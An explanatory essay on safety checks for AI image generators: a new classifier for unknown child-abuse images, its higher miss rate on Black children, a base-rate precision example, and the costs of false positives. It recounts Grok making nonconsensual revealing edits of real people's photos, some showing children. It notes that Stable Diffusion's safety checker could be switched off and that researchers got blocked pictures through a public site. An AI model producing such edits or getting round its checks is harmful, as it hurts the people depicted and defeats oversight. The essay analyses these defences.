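Hash matching can't find abuse images that nobody has identified before, including newly generated ones. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier meant to find such images. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST, which makes free safety software, isn't neutral, because it connected the classifier to its own review tool at launch. But developers of other such classifiers have published very little about how well theirs work.

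*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes how OpenAI released the classifier with guidance for developers and support for police investigators. Approved organizations can use it for free if they have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. The classifier's output is an estimate for a human reviewer to confirm. A separate signal indicates whether an abuse image may be AI-generated, which could help investigators who need to know whether there is a real child to find.

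Training such a classifier requires illegal images that an ordinary company is not allowed to collect. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that a partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and evaluate the model on access-controlled data from past cases.

OpenAI also estimated how the classifier would perform on images that users upload. It would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool but find about as many abusive ones, so each flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse.

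Newsroom America reports results from three companies that tested the classifier before launch. At fal, which runs image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

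These numbers measure different things. The first is the precision of the most confident flags. The second depends on when a company decides to ban someone. The third is recall for one kind of image, which does not measure how many harmless cartoons the classifier also flagged.

The largest weakness in the published results concerns race. The main signal missed about 38.7% of the abuse images tagged as showing a Black child, compared with 9.7% to 15.5% for the other racial groups in the test, so it was two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image of a Black child.

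The cause isn't known. The training data may have contained too few examples, or the images may have differed in quality or kind of scene. US racial categories are also an imprecise guide to what a classifier detects because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, they don't measure physical appearance. The team expects other classifiers to have similar gaps, because researchers have found demographic differences in text moderation and image filtering for years. Without published results, nobody outside the companies can compare the classifiers. One of the five authors, Camille François, also works at ROOST.

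A lower threshold would catch more images of Black children but also cause more false alarms. Fixing the gap itself would probably take better training data, for which OpenAI depends on other organizations.

The classifier was also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video. ROOST adds that the card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, which no company could build alone.

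### When most flags are false alarms

The card also warns that precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on live traffic. This can happen because abusive images are much rarer in live traffic. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of other images. The first column below shows a test set with equal numbers of both, and the second shows a day's traffic on a large service where one image in 100,000 is abusive.

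| | Test set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other images | 1,000 | 9,999,900 |
| Abuse images flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Other images flagged | 1 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 0.9% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. On live traffic, though, there are so many harmless images that a tiny error rate produces over a hundred false alarms for every correct flag. If *r* is recall, *a* is the false positive rate and *b* is the share of images that are abusive,

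precision = *r b* / ( *r b* + *a* (1 − *b*) )

When *b* is very small, higher recall hardly improves precision. Even a classifier that caught all 100 abuse images would have a precision of only 1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about nine in a million.

Raising *b* is often easier. Suppose the service first narrows the search, for example to accounts that have already triggered a warning, and one image in 100 from those accounts is abusive. The same classifier would have a precision of about 90%. A service can also act only on the highest scores, which raises precision but misses more abuse images.

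OpenAI's live estimate of "twice as likely" means little unless we know how likely it was before. If the old tool had the precision in the table, the new one would cut the number of flags from about 10,090 to 5,250 and raise precision from 0.9% to 1.7%. Reviewers would have about half as many images to check, but nearly all of them would still be harmless. The starting precision is invented, though, and may be far too pessimistic.

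### The cost of blocking too much

Because of a false alarm, an artist may lose a legitimate picture, or a parent may come under suspicion over a holiday photograph. A human reviewer also has to look at each flagged image, so false alarms delay the search for real abuse.

OpenAI's comparison gives a rough measure of this for its earlier tool. If the new classifier finds about as many abuse images with 48% fewer flags, nearly half of the old flags were unnecessary. People review the flags, so the unnecessary ones did not necessarily lead to wrongly blocked pictures, but a service that blocked automatically would have wrongly blocked a picture each time.

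The classifiers in the Safe Latent Diffusion study also had a false positive rate of about 9%, so a service that used them to check its output would withhold roughly one acceptable picture in eleven, at least for prompts like those in the test.

Developers seldom publish how often their checks block acceptable images. The test of Images 2.0 produced 2,427 pictures that the grader considered acceptable, but OpenAI does not report how many of them the checks would have blocked. A service could reach 100% recall by refusing every request, so recall alone isn't enough to judge its checks.

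### Grok and the editing of real people's photographs

A service can also allow too much. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. Most of the people were women who had not agreed to this, and some of the pictures showed children. Many users asked openly, in public replies to the person's own post, so recognizing these requests did not require a sophisticated classifier.

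In January 2026, the company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make such pictures, and those who did were easier to identify, but the change did not restrict what the pictures could show. Later that month, the company announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations.

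Filtering the training data would have been a poor way to prevent this. The user supplied the photograph of the person, and a general image model can learn what a bikini looks like from ordinary beach pictures. The edited pictures were harmful because the person had not consented, which isn't visible in the pixels. However, a service can treat an uploaded photograph of a real person differently from an invented character and forbid certain changes to it.

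### New rules without a new model

The announcement also shows that a company can change its checks without retraining the image model, which is an advantage over training-set filtering. If the check is a conventional classifier, adding a rule usually requires labelling new examples and retraining the classifier. A model that reads the policy as text can apply a new rule as soon as someone writes it, so a simple change could take effect the same day, although testing the new wording may well take longer than writing it.

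Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool of this kind. The company trained it on examples of applying policies, rewarded consistent judgements and taught it to explain them. OpenAI can now update its policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, but reasoning about each case takes more computing power and time.

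OpenAI used this flexibility for the image version of its biological safety policy. The safety model applies that policy to all inputs to and outputs from the Images 2.0 generator. OpenAI tested the model on 772 images in this risk category and reported that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text checks, but did not give the figures.

A flexible check suits rules that change often or depend on context. For instance, a company may want stricter limits on pictures of politicians during an election campaign and relax them afterwards. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new models often launch with stricter policies, which leaves room to loosen a rule that blocks too many harmless requests. A separate check can look for slurs and other forbidden text in pictures without any change to how the generator draws letters.

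None of these measures restrains someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because they can leave them out. The prompt check and the image check are separate programs, and steering is a few extra lines in the program that runs the denoising steps. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that withheld explicit pictures, but users could switch it off. Schramowski and colleagues used Lexica, a website that offered the model to the public, to try prompts that the checker normally blocked, and they got the pictures apparently without restriction. The site's operator could have kept the checker, and a law or a hosting company could require operators to do so. That requirement would be difficult to enforce on a private computer, where nobody else sees the prompts or the pictures.
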